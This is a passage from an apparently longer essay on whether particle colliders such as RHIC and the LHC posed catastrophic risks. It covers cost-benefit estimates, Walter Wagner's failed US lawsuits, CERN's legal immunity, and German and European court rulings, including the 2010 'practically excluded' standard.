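Posner's $250 million figure for the benefit was a guess. He said that he had "plucked" it "out of the air", and thought that even this was a gross exaggeration. RHIC was built to make a state of matter that existed in the first microsecond of the universe. John Huth, who chaired Harvard's physics department, told The Harvard Crimson that the results could "give us insight into the conditions of the early universe" and perhaps into black holes. Stephen Hawking made a much stronger claim about the Large Hadron Collider, calling it "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out".

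Defenders of particle physics can also point to spin-offs. Johnson explains that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989 to manage the information that the LHC project would generate. The Web has been worth far more than any collider has cost. But it came from the need to organize a huge project, not from anything the collisions revealed, so it is weak evidence that the next experiment will pay for itself.

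Posner's result depends heavily on such guesses. Johnson raised the benefit to $350 million a year, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) replaced the assumed chance of disaster with Dar and colleagues' bound of one in 500 million a year. This cut the cost of the risk from $500 million to $10 million, which would make RHIC worthwhile.

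The strangest input is the price of a life, which economists usually infer from the extra wages people demand for dangerous work. This gives about $5 million. Posner divided it by 100, arguing that people care proportionately less about very tiny risks. Johnson objects that someone killed by an unlikely accident is just as dead as anyone else. Parson adds that people tend to overestimate tiny risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and the risk from a strangelet is surely all three.

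The discount strongly affects how much risk is acceptable. Posner valued RHIC at $400 million before counting the risk. Dividing that by $500 trillion gives a break-even risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷ over ten years, or about 4,800 expected deaths. Although Posner opposed RHIC, these inputs therefore imply a far looser limit than Kent would accept. If each life is valued at the usual $5 million, Kent's 120 expected deaths would cost $600 million even without counting future people, and RHIC would fail the cost-benefit test.

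Refusing to put a finite value on the world doesn't avoid the problem either. Johnson points out that if the loss is infinite, a risk of exactly zero gives an expected loss of zero, but a risk of one in a trillion gives an infinite expected loss. Giddings and Mangano's phrase "no risk of any significance whatsoever" could describe either risk. Parson doubts that a decision like this would ever depend on such calculations, and thinks people would more probably choose between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, then find numbers to support their choice.

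Posner also wanted Congress to consider creating a federal board that would review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any project that posed "an undue risk to human survival". The board would still need some idea of how much risk was undue.

### Would a strict limit forbid physics?

In July 2008 a speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks proposed a policy that sounded to one listener like a ban on experimental physics. The speaker denied that it would have this effect, and the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does not say what the policy was in *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008). He reasoned that any experiment that creates a new situation carries some chance that the safety calculation is wrong. Under a strict enough rule, people could weigh a rock, but they could not expose it to X-rays without first showing that exactly similar X-rays hit rocks all the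 time, and they could not purify radium. Marie Curie died from the radiation of such substances, but radiation therapy has since saved many more people, and a ban in her time would have prevented all later physics.

Yudkowsky does not consider this argument decisive. He asks readers to imagine every possible universe, each with its own laws of physics, and to compare species that put off new experiments until they have made themselves more intelligent with species that go ahead. He writes that it is "not clear-cut" which group would survive more often.

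In the comments, one reader tried to calculate the largest acceptable risk. The reader assumed that all the scientific knowledge people could gain before they learn to enhance their own intelligence is worth a 10% chance of destroying the world. If physics is a tenth of that knowledge and the LHC will supply a hundredth of the physics, the LHC is worth a risk of 10⁻⁴. Another reader replied that particle physics is probably worth much less than its share of scientific knowledge would suggest. A third pointed out that most science could wait a couple of thousand years, so an experiment could be postponed rather than abandoned.

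The table gives expected deaths for a population of six billion, except where it states another figure.

| Source of the level | Probability of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of *Should We Ban Physics?* | 10⁻⁴ for the LHC | 600,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, first version ("comfortable") | 10⁻⁴ over ten years | 600,000 |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the bomb | 18,000 (about 7,000 with 2.3 billion people) |
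| Break-even point of Posner's figures | 8 × 10⁻⁷ over ten years | 4,800 |
| Ord and colleagues' assumed limit | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the LHC | 1,000 (with 6.5 billion people) |
| Dar and colleagues ("safe and stringent") | 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years | 120 |
| Asteroid test, stricter figure | 10⁻⁹ a year | 6 a year |
| Kent, from nuclear-waste rules | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000006 a year |
| Kent, counting future people | 10⁻²² a year | 0.00001 a year (with 10¹⁷ future people) |

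The usual reply to the fear of a ban is that the true risk may be far below the upper bound, and a true risk of zero would satisfy every limit in the table. Kapusta contrasts a bound of one in five million with a lottery that has five million tickets. Somebody is sure to win eventually, but RHIC might run forever without any danger, because the bound reflects doubt about the laws of nature. This is correct, so a strict limit on the true risk might forbid very few experiments. But the people who give permission do not know the true risk. Kent says that if a bound is their only reassurance, they should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. A bound that fails this test can still support a case that also has good theoretical arguments.

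Even with good theory, the strictest limits look out of reach. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for the LHC, the chance of a mistake in the safety argument alone leaves a risk of one in a billion, a million times Kent's 10⁻¹⁵. No written review could plausibly show that its own errors matter so little. In practice, then, a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ on the total risk could come close to the ban that Yudkowsky described. (German courts sidestep the difficulty by asking whether harm is "practically excluded", without naming a figure.)

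Kent replied to the complaint that such limits were "impossibly Utopian" by saying that people would have to reconsider them if nobody could apply them consistently, but wanted to see this shown for particular cases first. The bounds on RHIC's risk could almost certainly have been much stronger if physicists had done more theoretical work and tested their understanding with cautious early experiments before using the machine fully. Kent was willing to accept the delay this would have caused to some interesting physics.

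Kent also conceded that benefits might justify a looser limit. A collider discovery has some small chance of saving a great many future lives, and that chance could be as large as 10⁻¹⁵ or larger. Anyone who counts future people as possible victims must also count them as possible beneficiaries. But a laboratory that relied on this argument would have to admit that it was asking the public to accept a risk in return for a benefit. Brookhaven and CERN never made the argument, because they maintained that there was no risk.

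## Asking a United States court to stop the collider

No regulator had the power to overrule Brookhaven or CERN, so Walter Wagner went to court. Between 1999 and 2010 he pursued three lawsuits in the United States, one of them with Luis Sancho. He lost all three, and no judge considered the physics.

### Two suits over RHIC

Wagner filed his first suit in California in May 1999, although the laboratory was in New York. In 2000 he filed again in New York, which Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SBU Professor, Historian, Puts “Doomsday” Scenarios in Perspective* describes as a last-minute attempt to keep the collider from starting. According to Cartlidge, the New York court dismissed that case because the California suit was still active. The California courts dismissed theirs for lack of jurisdiction in June 2001, when RHIC had already been colliding gold for a year.

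That was a serious mistake, because RHIC was a much better target for an American lawsuit than the LHC. The Department of Energy had paid for RHIC and approved its operation, while the LHC could be described as a foreign project with a little American money in it.

### The complaint of March 2008

Wagner and Sancho filed their complaint against the LHC on 21 March 2008 in the federal district court in Hawaii, where both said they lived. They argued that the collider might destroy the Earth by creating a strangelet, a microscopic black hole or a magnetic monopole, but acknowledged that other scientific theories predicted other outcomes. Discover reported that they wanted a restraining order against CERN, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, the government's particle physics laboratory near Chicago.

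Even a well-founded fear is not a legal claim, so Wagner and Sancho had to identify a law that starting the LHC would break. Johnson points out that a court can easily forbid a threatened illegal act, but CERN was planning only to switch on its machine.

Wagner and Sancho relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible agency must publish a study of the likely effects, ways to reduce them, and alternatives. An agency that is unsure whether it needs the full study can make a shorter assessment first, and may stop there if it finds no significant impact. NEPA does not forbid an agency to do something dangerous once it has studied the danger. As Johnson says, Wagner and Sancho could at best have won a pause while the government wrote the study, which might have given them time to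 rouse public opposition.

They also cited two European policy documents, the European Commission's "Science and Society Action Plan" and one setting out the precautionary principle, a guide to when governments should step in to prevent possible harm to health or the environment. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed this part of the case at a hearing on 2 September because neither document had become part of American law.

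### A defendant that stayed away

CERN was the only defendant that could switch the collider off. Wagner conceded that the court had no jurisdiction over CERN unless it agreed to appear, according to ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs Want to Stop Particle Accelerator and Earth's Oblivion*. He hoped instead to stop Fermilab and the Department of Energy from supplying materials and help. Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, adds that Wagner did not know whether CERN would appear and had named it as a defendant to save money.

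CERN did not appear in court. On 1 July the plaintiffs asked the court to declare CERN in default, and in August they submitted a draft judgment and requested a permanent injunction. The Swiss embassy then wrote to the court that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the plaintiffs had delivered the complaint. Gillmor dismissed the whole case without settling that dispute.

Johnson thinks CERN was more exposed to an American lawsuit than Wagner supposed. Its treaties with France and Switzerland protect it from lawsuits in those countries, but not in the United States. Fermilab was due to handle about an eighth of the LHC's data, and Johnson argues that this work alone would have given Illinois courts jurisdiction over CERN. That may be right, but an Illinois judge would have had trouble enforcing an order in Geneva, where CERN's immunity applies.

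The plan to cut off American supplies came too late. According to the government's evidence, the United States had already finished its share of the construction, and the parts were in Geneva under CERN's control.

Three physicists, Richard Wilson and the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, submitted a brief in August as *amici curiae*, outsiders who offer a court information or argument. Judge Gillmor rejected it at the hearing because nothing showed that the three had been involved in filing it, and because it consisted of "unsupported argument". They resubmitted it with sworn statements, and she accepted it on 26 September, the day she decided the case. She wrote in her order that she had considered the brief, but she did not discuss its contents.

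Wagner apparently read the brief as partly supporting his side, perhaps because Wilczek, one of the three who submitted it, had been the first to bring up strangelets in public. The three submitted another brief on appeal to correct him, according to *But the World Might Explode*, a summary by the Atlantic Legal Foundation, which filed that brief for them.

### Why the district court dismissed the case

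Gillmor's order concerns the American share of the project. Federal courts in the United States can hear only the kinds of case that the law assigns to them, and plaintiffs must show that their case qualifies. Wagner and Sancho had not tried to. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, they seemed to believe that filing in a federal court was enough to give it jurisdiction. Gillmor found one possible basis for jurisdiction, that the government might have violated the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The government could have done so only if its part in the LHC was a "major Federal action".

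Earlier decisions set no fixed threshold for treating a project with several backers as federal. Under those decisions, the judge had to consider how much of the money was federal and how much control the government had.

The Department of Energy had contributed $450 million to construction and the National Science Foundation $81 million. Their combined $531 million was about 9% of the LHC's cost, which the government put at $5.84 billion. In earlier cases, courts had found that federal shares of 10%, 6% and 1.6% were too small. Gillmor noted that other sources put the LHC's cost much higher, which would have made the American share even smaller.

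The judge did not count the money for running the machine, reasoning that funds an agency has only budgeted are not yet an irreversible commitment. This money included about $63 million that the Department of Energy had budgeted for fiscal year 2008. That year had four days left when she ruled, so the department had presumably spent most of it. Counting it would probably not have saved the case, because the plaintiffs' argument about control was even weaker.

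Under a 1997 agreement with CERN, the United States helped build 38 of the collider's roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of its four detectors. It could send an observer to the CERN Council but had no vote and no part in decisions about money, policy or management. Wagner and Sancho disputed this at the hearing but offered no substantial written evidence. Gillmor therefore found that there was no major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction.

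The size of the feared disaster played no part in this reasoning. The regulation that Gillmor quoted defined major federal actions as including those "with effects that may be major and which are potentially subject to Federal control". The end of the world would be a major effect, but the definition also required federal control, and she decided the case on that requirement. Her decision is hard to fault on the evidence she had. However, it means that the US government could pay for 9% of any foreign experiment, however dangerous, without having to study the danger under NEPA.

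The judge wrote that the plaintiffs' case reflected a disagreement among scientists that was "of concern to more than just the physicists". But she said Congress had not passed NEPA so that people could argue about it in federal court. Quoting a 1983 Supreme Court decision, she said such objections belonged in the political process.

By then the American political process could do very little. Congress had already provided the construction money, and the United States had no vote at CERN. The collider had also started up eight days after the hearing, while Gillmor was still considering her decision, and had stopped only because of the faulty electrical connection.

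The judge did not need to decide the government's other arguments, which were that the plaintiffs lacked standing, that no order she could make would help them, and that they had sued too late. Tan's post about the case on a law review's blog reports the government's argument on timing, which was that any duty to study the LHC arose when the agencies committed themselves to it in 1997 or 1998. The six-year limit for such suits would then have run out by 2004. But Giddings did not publish his calculation that the LHC might make black holes until 2001. A study written on time would almost certainly have left black holes out, and people who learned of the danger from his paper would have had only about three years to sue.

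Cuniberti, a specialist in cross-border disputes, found the order disappointing because it was based entirely on the internal rules of the federal courts. It did not settle whether a state court could have heard the case, or whether a federal court could have heard it on a ground the plaintiffs had not raised.

### The appeal

Wagner appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case in Honolulu in June 2010. They ruled against him on 24 August in a short decision, which Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* prints in full. An appeals court may uphold a ruling for a different reason from the lower court's. The judges did so here, finding that Wagner lacked standing, an issue Gillmor had not addressed.

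To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury, a causal link between it and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that winning would remedy it. Wagner failed on all three. A future injury counts only if there is a "credible threat of harm". The judges held that he had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough.

Wagner would have lost even if he had shown a credible threat. CERN had proposed and built the collider, and the American government did not control it, so the government's failure to prepare an environmental statement would not have caused the destruction of the Earth. A ruling in his favour also could not have stopped the collider, because CERN was not a party to the case and nobody had properly served it with the complaint.

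| Question | District court, 2008 | Appeals court, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the American role a "major Federal action"? | No | Not decided |
| Did Wagner have standing? | Not decided | No |
| Had the plaintiffs sued too late? | Not decided | Not decided |
| Was CERN properly before the court? | Not decided | No |
| Could the LHC destroy the Earth? | Not decided | Not decided, except that Wagner had shown no credible threat |

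The appeals decision in the last entry is the closest any American judge came to the safety question, but it cites no safety review and no physics. It does not explain why the threat was not credible, or how probable a disaster would have to be before a plaintiff could sue over it.

### Can anyone sue over an unprecedented risk?

The credible-threat rule does not automatically exclude dangers that have never occurred. People living below a cracked dam could presumably sue before it burst, because engineers know that cracks can make a dam fail. For the colliders, any evidence of danger had to come from theory. If CERN's own reviewers had put the risk at one in a thousand, Wagner could have shown their report to the judges. But the official reviewers had all concluded that the colliders were safe, and Wagner's own arguments had persuaded hardly any physicists. On that record, a finding of no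 credible threat seems fair, whatever one thinks of the rule.

The rule's main weakness is that it has courts consider the chance of harm to the plaintiff but not how many other people would be harmed. They will therefore miss risks that are tiny for each person but large in total. A one-in-ten-million risk would be negligible for Wagner alone, but across the world's population at the time it comes to 650 expected deaths.

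According to Tan, the government also argued that Sancho had alleged no credible injury personal to him, since the LHC would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. In their brief on appeal, the physicists likewise argued that there was no "particularized" injury. If judges accepted this, people could sue over a danger to one village but not over a danger to everyone. The appeals court did not adopt the argument, and it looks wrong, because each person killed in such a disaster would lose their own life.

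The standing requirement also fits badly with the purpose of NEPA. Wagner asked for a study of whether the LHC was dangerous, but to get one he first had to show that the danger was credible. A plaintiff who could already show that would have less need of the study. Still, judges need some way to turn people away, because if imagining a catastrophe were enough, a single determined objector could delay any experiment in the country. Johnson, who wants courts to hear such cases, admits the danger of "frivolous objectors".

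An older decision shows that American judges have sometimes given much more weight to the size of a possible loss. In the 1940s a railway in eastern Kentucky sued a coal company that was removing the coal pillars holding up its mine, fearing that the mountainside would slide onto the track. Experts disagreed, and the trial judge refused an injunction, partly because a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. In 1946 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

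Johnson thinks those words apply directly to black holes, but they are less helpful than they sound because the danger in the landslide case was better established. The trial judge had found that some slipping of the ground was probable, and everyone knew that landslides kill people, so only the timing was in doubt. No court had found even a small chance that the LHC would make a dangerous black hole. Decisions of this kind are also rare. Johnson cites a 1982 New York case as an example of a judge stopping a dangerous project in advance, but he acknowledges in a footnote that the judge refused the injunction for lack of proof.

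The other two parts of the standing test depend on who controls the machine, so a suit over an American collider, or an American AI system, would start from a stronger position than Wagner's. A suit over RHIC would have passed both parts, because the Department of Energy could have shut the collider down at any time and a court could have ordered it to do so. The plaintiff would still have had to show a credible threat, at a time when physicists had not yet agreed on how to interpret the evidence from the Moon. To decide that, a judge would have had to form some view of the safety case, and Johnson has suggested how a judge might do so without redoing the physics.

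### What has happened to NEPA since

That stronger suit would now be harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court considered the approval of an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin. A lower court had found the environmental study too narrow. All eight justices who took part held that the lower court had not deferred enough to the agency, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects that the railway might serve.

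Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that the main principle for judges in NEPA cases "can be stated in a word: Deference". Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, adds that the White House Council on Environmental Quality had rescinded its NEPA regulations not long before. Gillmor had taken her definition of a major federal action from those regulations.

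Another law firm's note, Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, identifies two further points that bear on colliders. An agency need not analyse effects that it has no authority to prevent, which would count against another suit like Wagner's over a machine in Geneva. And a court that finds a study inadequate need not suspend the project while the agency does more work. Johnson thought a NEPA suit against the LHC could achieve a pause at most, but under the 2025 decision a plaintiff could win without getting one.

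## Asking European courts to stop the collider

European governments paid for CERN and voted on its programme, so objectors in Europe could take legal action against those with real power over the collider. Wagner never managed that in Hawaii. But CERN itself was almost impossible to sue.

### CERN's immunity

CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) gives the organization "immunity from legal process" in its official activities, which plainly include running a collider. Article 5 allows four exceptions. The CERN Council can waive the immunity in a particular case, and people can sue over a road accident involving a CERN vehicle, enforce an arbitration award, or bring a counterclaim after CERN has sued them. A German who feared that the collider would destroy the Earth therefore could not sue CERN unless the Council waived its immunity.

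Article 16 obliges CERN to provide a fair way of settling disputes over damage it has caused, but this does little to help someone trying to prevent damage. Article 15 preserves each member state's right to take precautionary measures for its own security, normally after trying to agree on them with CERN, but only a government can use that right.

The Protocol had been in force for about a year and a half when the LHC started. As CERN explained when states signed it, it gave the organization privileges in the other member states similar to those it already had in France and Switzerland. *Safeguarding the Far Future*, Arvidsson's (2023) doctoral thesis on the collider dispute, gives the usual justification for such treaties, that international organizations need legal security to work efficiently. That is reasonable for most purposes, since judges in 20 countries could otherwise have given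 CERN contradictory orders about the same machine. But the Protocol left national judges unable to order CERN to do anything about a danger to their own countries.

The objectors therefore turned to the member states. They argued that a government with a vote at CERN has to use its influence there to protect its people.

### An emergency request in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. In late August 2008 three people, one each from Switzerland, Germany and Austria, filed a complaint about the collider. Accounts differ on whom the complaint was against. Johnson's court papers describe a case against Austria. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, an article sympathetic to the objectors, describes a case against CERN and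 its 20 member states. CERN has not joined the Convention, so the complaint could have succeeded only against states.

The applicants relied heavily on Otto Rössler's theory of black holes. They also included Rainer Plaga's paper, which had come out too late for CERN's June safety review to consider. According to Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights*, they wanted the collider shut down until the court had ruled. Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine* reports that they also hoped to start a debate about such experiments.

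The court refused the emergency order on 29 August, three days after the filing, and gave no reasons. The refusal is weak evidence about the merits, because the court refuses most such requests. The European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2008* records about 3,200 of them that year. The judges granted almost 750, mostly in immigration and asylum cases, where a particular person typically faces removal from the country within days.

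The complaint itself was still pending. Markus Goritschnig, speaking for the objectors, said the refusal was "not a negative sign as such", and a spokeswoman for the court expected the proceedings to take several years. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* also reported that the judges had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. The court does not seem to have issued a judgment on that question. It rejects most applications in brief, unpublished decisions, and probably rejected this one the same way.

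### From Zürich to Münster

Schröter, the plaintiff in the other European cases, was a German citizen living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. In June 2008 she sued CERN itself there, despite its immunity. It is unclear whether any Swiss court ruled on the suit. Pappas, in *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, writes that a Swiss court rejected her, but this looks like a misreading of a news agency report. AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) mentions an earlier attempt "to stop the work of CERN in Switzerland", but at a court in Karlsruhe, Germany.

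Schröter's German cases went much further. She asked the judges to make the German government use its means under international law to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. She did not ask them to give orders to CERN itself. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2008 | Administrative Court, Cologne | Refused an emergency order, two days before the first beam |
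| November and December 2008 | Higher Administrative Court, Münster | Rejected her appeals |
| 18 February 2010 | Federal Constitutional Court, Karlsruhe | Declined to accept her constitutional complaint |
| October 2012 | Higher Administrative Court, Münster | Rejected her claim again |

In 2008 the judges in Cologne and Münster found the danger too improbable to require the government to intervene. In their view, the government had assessed the risk without obviously leaving out any relevant scenario, and had stayed within its discretion in deciding not to act.

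By October 2012 the LHC had been colliding protons for almost three years, though still below its design energy. The Münster judges cited CERN's own safety reports and said, in AFP's translation, that there was "no evidence to doubt the correctness" of them. They were therefore asking Schröter to discredit reviews that CERN itself had commissioned, which would be hard for any private citizen. But she had also produced nothing that would have made an impartial physicist doubt them.

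### The standard set in Karlsruhe

The most useful ruling on such risks is BVerfG (2010), an order that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) issued on 18 February 2010 under file number 2 BvR 2502/08. The three judges ruled against Schröter, but they also set out how far a state must go to prevent a scientific experiment from causing a global catastrophe.

They started from the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2 of the German constitution. German courts have long held that, besides forbidding the state to kill people, this right gives it a duty to protect them from dangers created by others. Ordinarily a court will find a breach of this duty only if the state has taken no precautions, or if its precautions are entirely unsuitable or fall far short (paragraph 11).

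Under the judges' sliding scale, the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act (paragraph 12). If many people could suffer serious harm, early signs that the danger might materialize are in principle enough to require action. For a disaster "of apocalyptic proportions", the top of the scale, the standard is that it must be "practically excluded" (*praktisch ausgeschlossen*) as a consequence of a scientific project, given the state of science and technology.

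Under paragraph 13, a state must take suitable precautions if there is an intelligible way for a catastrophe to happen and either scientists are discussing it or experts at least cannot fully exclude it. If the state takes part in the activity that creates the risk, it must abstain. This last requirement could have mattered a great deal for Germany, as a member of CERN.

The judges then limited this duty. They held that someone who points to a hypothetical chain of events without raising reasonable doubt of this kind has shown only a residual risk. Human knowledge is limited, so nobody can rule out every future disaster with absolute certainty. In a society built on science and technology, all citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains.

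A government may accept residual risks when it supports research, because large experiments in basic science would otherwise hardly be possible (paragraph 14). But it must use all available sources of knowledge and obtain an expert analysis of the risk.

The German judges required a lower probability of harm when the possible harm was greater, much as a calculation of expected deaths weighs probability and size together. The American standing rule made no such adjustment.

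They gave no figure for "practically excluded", however, and probably could not have. As the possible harm grows, the tolerated probability falls towards zero, and only the concept of residual risk keeps it from reaching zero. The type of doubt therefore matters more than its size. The state must act on a doubt that arises within accepted science, even if the probability is small, but it need not act on a doubt about whether accepted science is true.

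This bears on Ord and colleagues' worry that a safety argument may itself be wrong. If the best available physics is mistaken in a way nobody can yet detect, the German judges would class the danger as residual. They wrote that a government may rely on scientific knowledge that has proved itself so far, although such knowledge is always open to correction (paragraph 22). An error in a calculation is different, because a second team could find it. The duty to exhaust the sources of knowledge might well require a government to have the calculations checked, although the judges did not discuss this.

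### Why the complaint failed

A person must normally finish in the lower courts before going to the Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. This rule could easily have stopped Schröter, whose main case was still unfinished. The judges made an exception because the LHC would probably reach the energy she feared before that case ended, and if she was right the loss would be final (paragraph 8). They also did not object that Germany had only one of the 20 votes at CERN, although a similar lack of control had helped defeat Wagner's case.

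She failed partly because the German separation of powers leaves assessing the science to the executive, and a court only checks whether the executive has done it properly (paragraphs 19 and 20). The government has to consider every tenable scientific view but need not act on each one. The lower courts found that the government considered a danger from the LHC ruled out by the state of science. Even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their theoretical models, while the majority thought those models' assumptions were impossible (paragraph 21).

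The judges refused to treat a theory as an objective reason for doubt just because nobody had refuted it. They reasoned that physicists disagree all the time, so if a purely theoretical objection counted until someone disproved it, nobody could run an experiment.

The judges also found that Schröter had not substantiated the alleged danger. They said a warning must be coherent and address the evidence against it. In an advanced field such as physics, it must also reach an adequate technical level. A general mistrust of the laws of physics is not enough (paragraph 24), and neither is a demand that the state disprove the warning (paragraph 23).

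According to Science 2.0, Rössler answered the neutron-star argument by saying that these stars are superfluid, so a black hole would pass through them without friction. Schröter's complaint included "superfluidity" among its supporting ideas, along with something called an "atto-quasar". By her own account, nobody had published these ideas in a scientific journal or worked them out even in outline. Rössler's answer also did not address the more important evidence from white dwarfs.

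The judges also worried that opponents could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning if a court accepted a chain of events that someone had devised for one particular experiment and that nobody could check independently (paragraph 25).

Finally, the judges held that a complainant has to show some conceivable connection between the experiment and the alleged harm, even when that harm is the destruction of the Earth (paragraph 26). Schröter had not done so. The judges contrasted the case with two decisions from the late 1970s about nuclear power stations. Everyone in those cases agreed that the reactors contained deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. In Schröter's case, the government denied that the collider posed any danger that needed controlling.

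Because the complaint failed on these grounds, the judges did not have to decide whether Germany's duty to protect applies when the danger comes from an international organization it belongs to (paragraph 27). This leaves a serious gap, because CERN itself is immune from suit. If Germany's duty does not apply either, nobody in Germany could enforce the standard against a collider near Geneva.

### Can anyone use the standard?

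The strict standard and the strict entry condition are compatible in principle. Paragraphs 12 and 13 set out a government's duty to its citizens, and the later paragraphs set out what citizens must present before a judge will check whether the government has met it. Courts often demand a lot of governments and still turn away people with no case. Schröter would probably have lost under any workable rule. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

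The two rules are in tension because the judges took them from different kinds of case. The phrase "practically excluded" goes back to the court's 1978 decision on the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. German authorities must refuse to license a nuclear plant unless the operator has taken the precautions that the state of science and technology requires, so the operator must make the case for safety. For the entry condition, the judges cited a 1987 decision about American chemical weapons stored in Germany and a 2002 decision about a mobile-phone mast. In both cases, citizens wanted the state to protect them better and had to show that existing protection was inadequate.

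CERN did not need a German licence for the LHC. The judges therefore adopted the demanding standard from nuclear law without the licensing procedure that makes it effective, and left an individual objector to supply the evidence. A licensing authority could have asked CERN hard questions without first proving that the machine was dangerous.

A complaint based on Plaga's paper would have tested the standard better than Schröter's did. The paper offered a specific mechanism and an answer to the evidence from white dwarfs, so the complaint would have come much closer to what the judges wanted. Whether the German government would then have had to act depends on what counts as scientists "discussing" a catastrophe under paragraph 13.

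If any unresolved disagreement among physicists counts, Germany should have pressed CERN for precautions at least until Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had used, published their answer in 2009. The government could have decided that Giddings and Mangano's reply, which came within the month, was enough if only warnings that still stand after experts reply count. Paragraphs 20 and 21 support the second reading, because the judges there let the majority view prevail over models that nobody had strictly refuted. On that reading, a catastrophe counts as practically excluded once the government reasonably believes the scientists who say so, which is a much weaker standard than the phrase suggests.

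There is a good argument for leaving it there, because judges are badly placed to choose between theories of gravity, and a rule that favoured the minority would give every dissenter a veto. But the government was helping to pay for the collider, so it had a stake in the risk it was assessing. Schröter complained that the government had adopted the prevailing opinion without checking it. The judges replied that this did not violate constitutional law (paragraph 18), and they did not say what the government's own assessment had consisted of. They could have asked for those details under paragraph 14 without taking a side on the physics.

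The order also has less authority than its wording suggests. Three judges issued it without a hearing and rejected the complaint as inadmissible, so the passage on apocalyptic harm did not decide the case. They said they were applying settled principles (paragraph 7). The passage is still a considered statement from a major constitutional court on how much risk of an apocalypse a state may allow.

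### What the climate cases changed

Since 2010, courts have dealt with many more claims about future harm to whole populations. Nearly all concern climate change, and Arvidsson treats them as an analogy for the collider suits.

In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by an environmental group called the Urgenda Foundation, that required the Netherlands to cut greenhouse-gas emissions to at least a quarter below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that a state may have to act against a danger that is decades away and may never happen, and that this duty can cover the whole population.

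The German Constitutional Court followed in March 2021, finding part of the federal climate law unconstitutional. The law had left too many of the emissions cuts until after 2030, when making them might require drastic restrictions on people's freedom. That reasoning is of little use against a collider, because the feared harm is death rather than restrictions on freedom. The court did not find that Germany had breached its duty to protect, but it did say that a person's own rights can be at stake even when a danger affects a very large number of people. In the Hawaii case, the American government had argued almost the opposite.

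In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled on a case brought by four Swiss women and an association, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz. According to the court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, people have a right to effective protection by the state from serious harm caused by climate change. But the court held that only the association could bring the complaint, because the four women did not qualify as victims.

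On the same day, the court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other states. The Law Gazette reported that the applicants had not first used the courts in Portugal, and that the judges found no jurisdiction over the other states. A complaint against all of CERN's member states at once, like the one described in 2008, would now almost certainly fail against most of them.

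Individuals have had little success in Strasbourg since. Peters (2026), in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, attributes the growing number of rejected cases largely to the court's narrow view of who counts as a victim. ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025) listed nine climate cases found inadmissible by December 2025, some of them older than the KlimaSeniorinnen ruling. In the latest, *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, the applicants wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels. Like the applicants in the collider suits, they were asking a government to stop a particular activity. The court found that the three individual applicants had not shown that climate change affected them personally (European Court of Human Rights, *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria*, 2025).

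Someone who feared a collider would have trouble passing this test. The danger, if real, would threaten their own life, but it would threaten everyone else's equally, and the test exists to keep out people who complain on behalf of the general public. An association might do better, but the judges justified the Swiss association's right to sue by the special features of climate change, so they might not extend it to other dangers.

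The climate rulings make it harder for a government to dismiss a claim because the harm is distant or would affect everyone, but they don't relax the requirement that Schröter failed to meet. Climate litigants, like the opponents of nuclear power, start with an acknowledged danger, since scientists broadly agree that greenhouse gases cause serious harm. Schröter could not, because scientists broadly agreed that the LHC posed no danger.

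## Judging a scientific dispute from outside the science

No judge ever ruled on whether the LHC was dangerous, so nobody knows how one would have decided the question. In 2009 Johnson proposed that a judge who cannot follow the physics could examine the physicists and how they worked, rather than their equations.

### Why the usual methods fail

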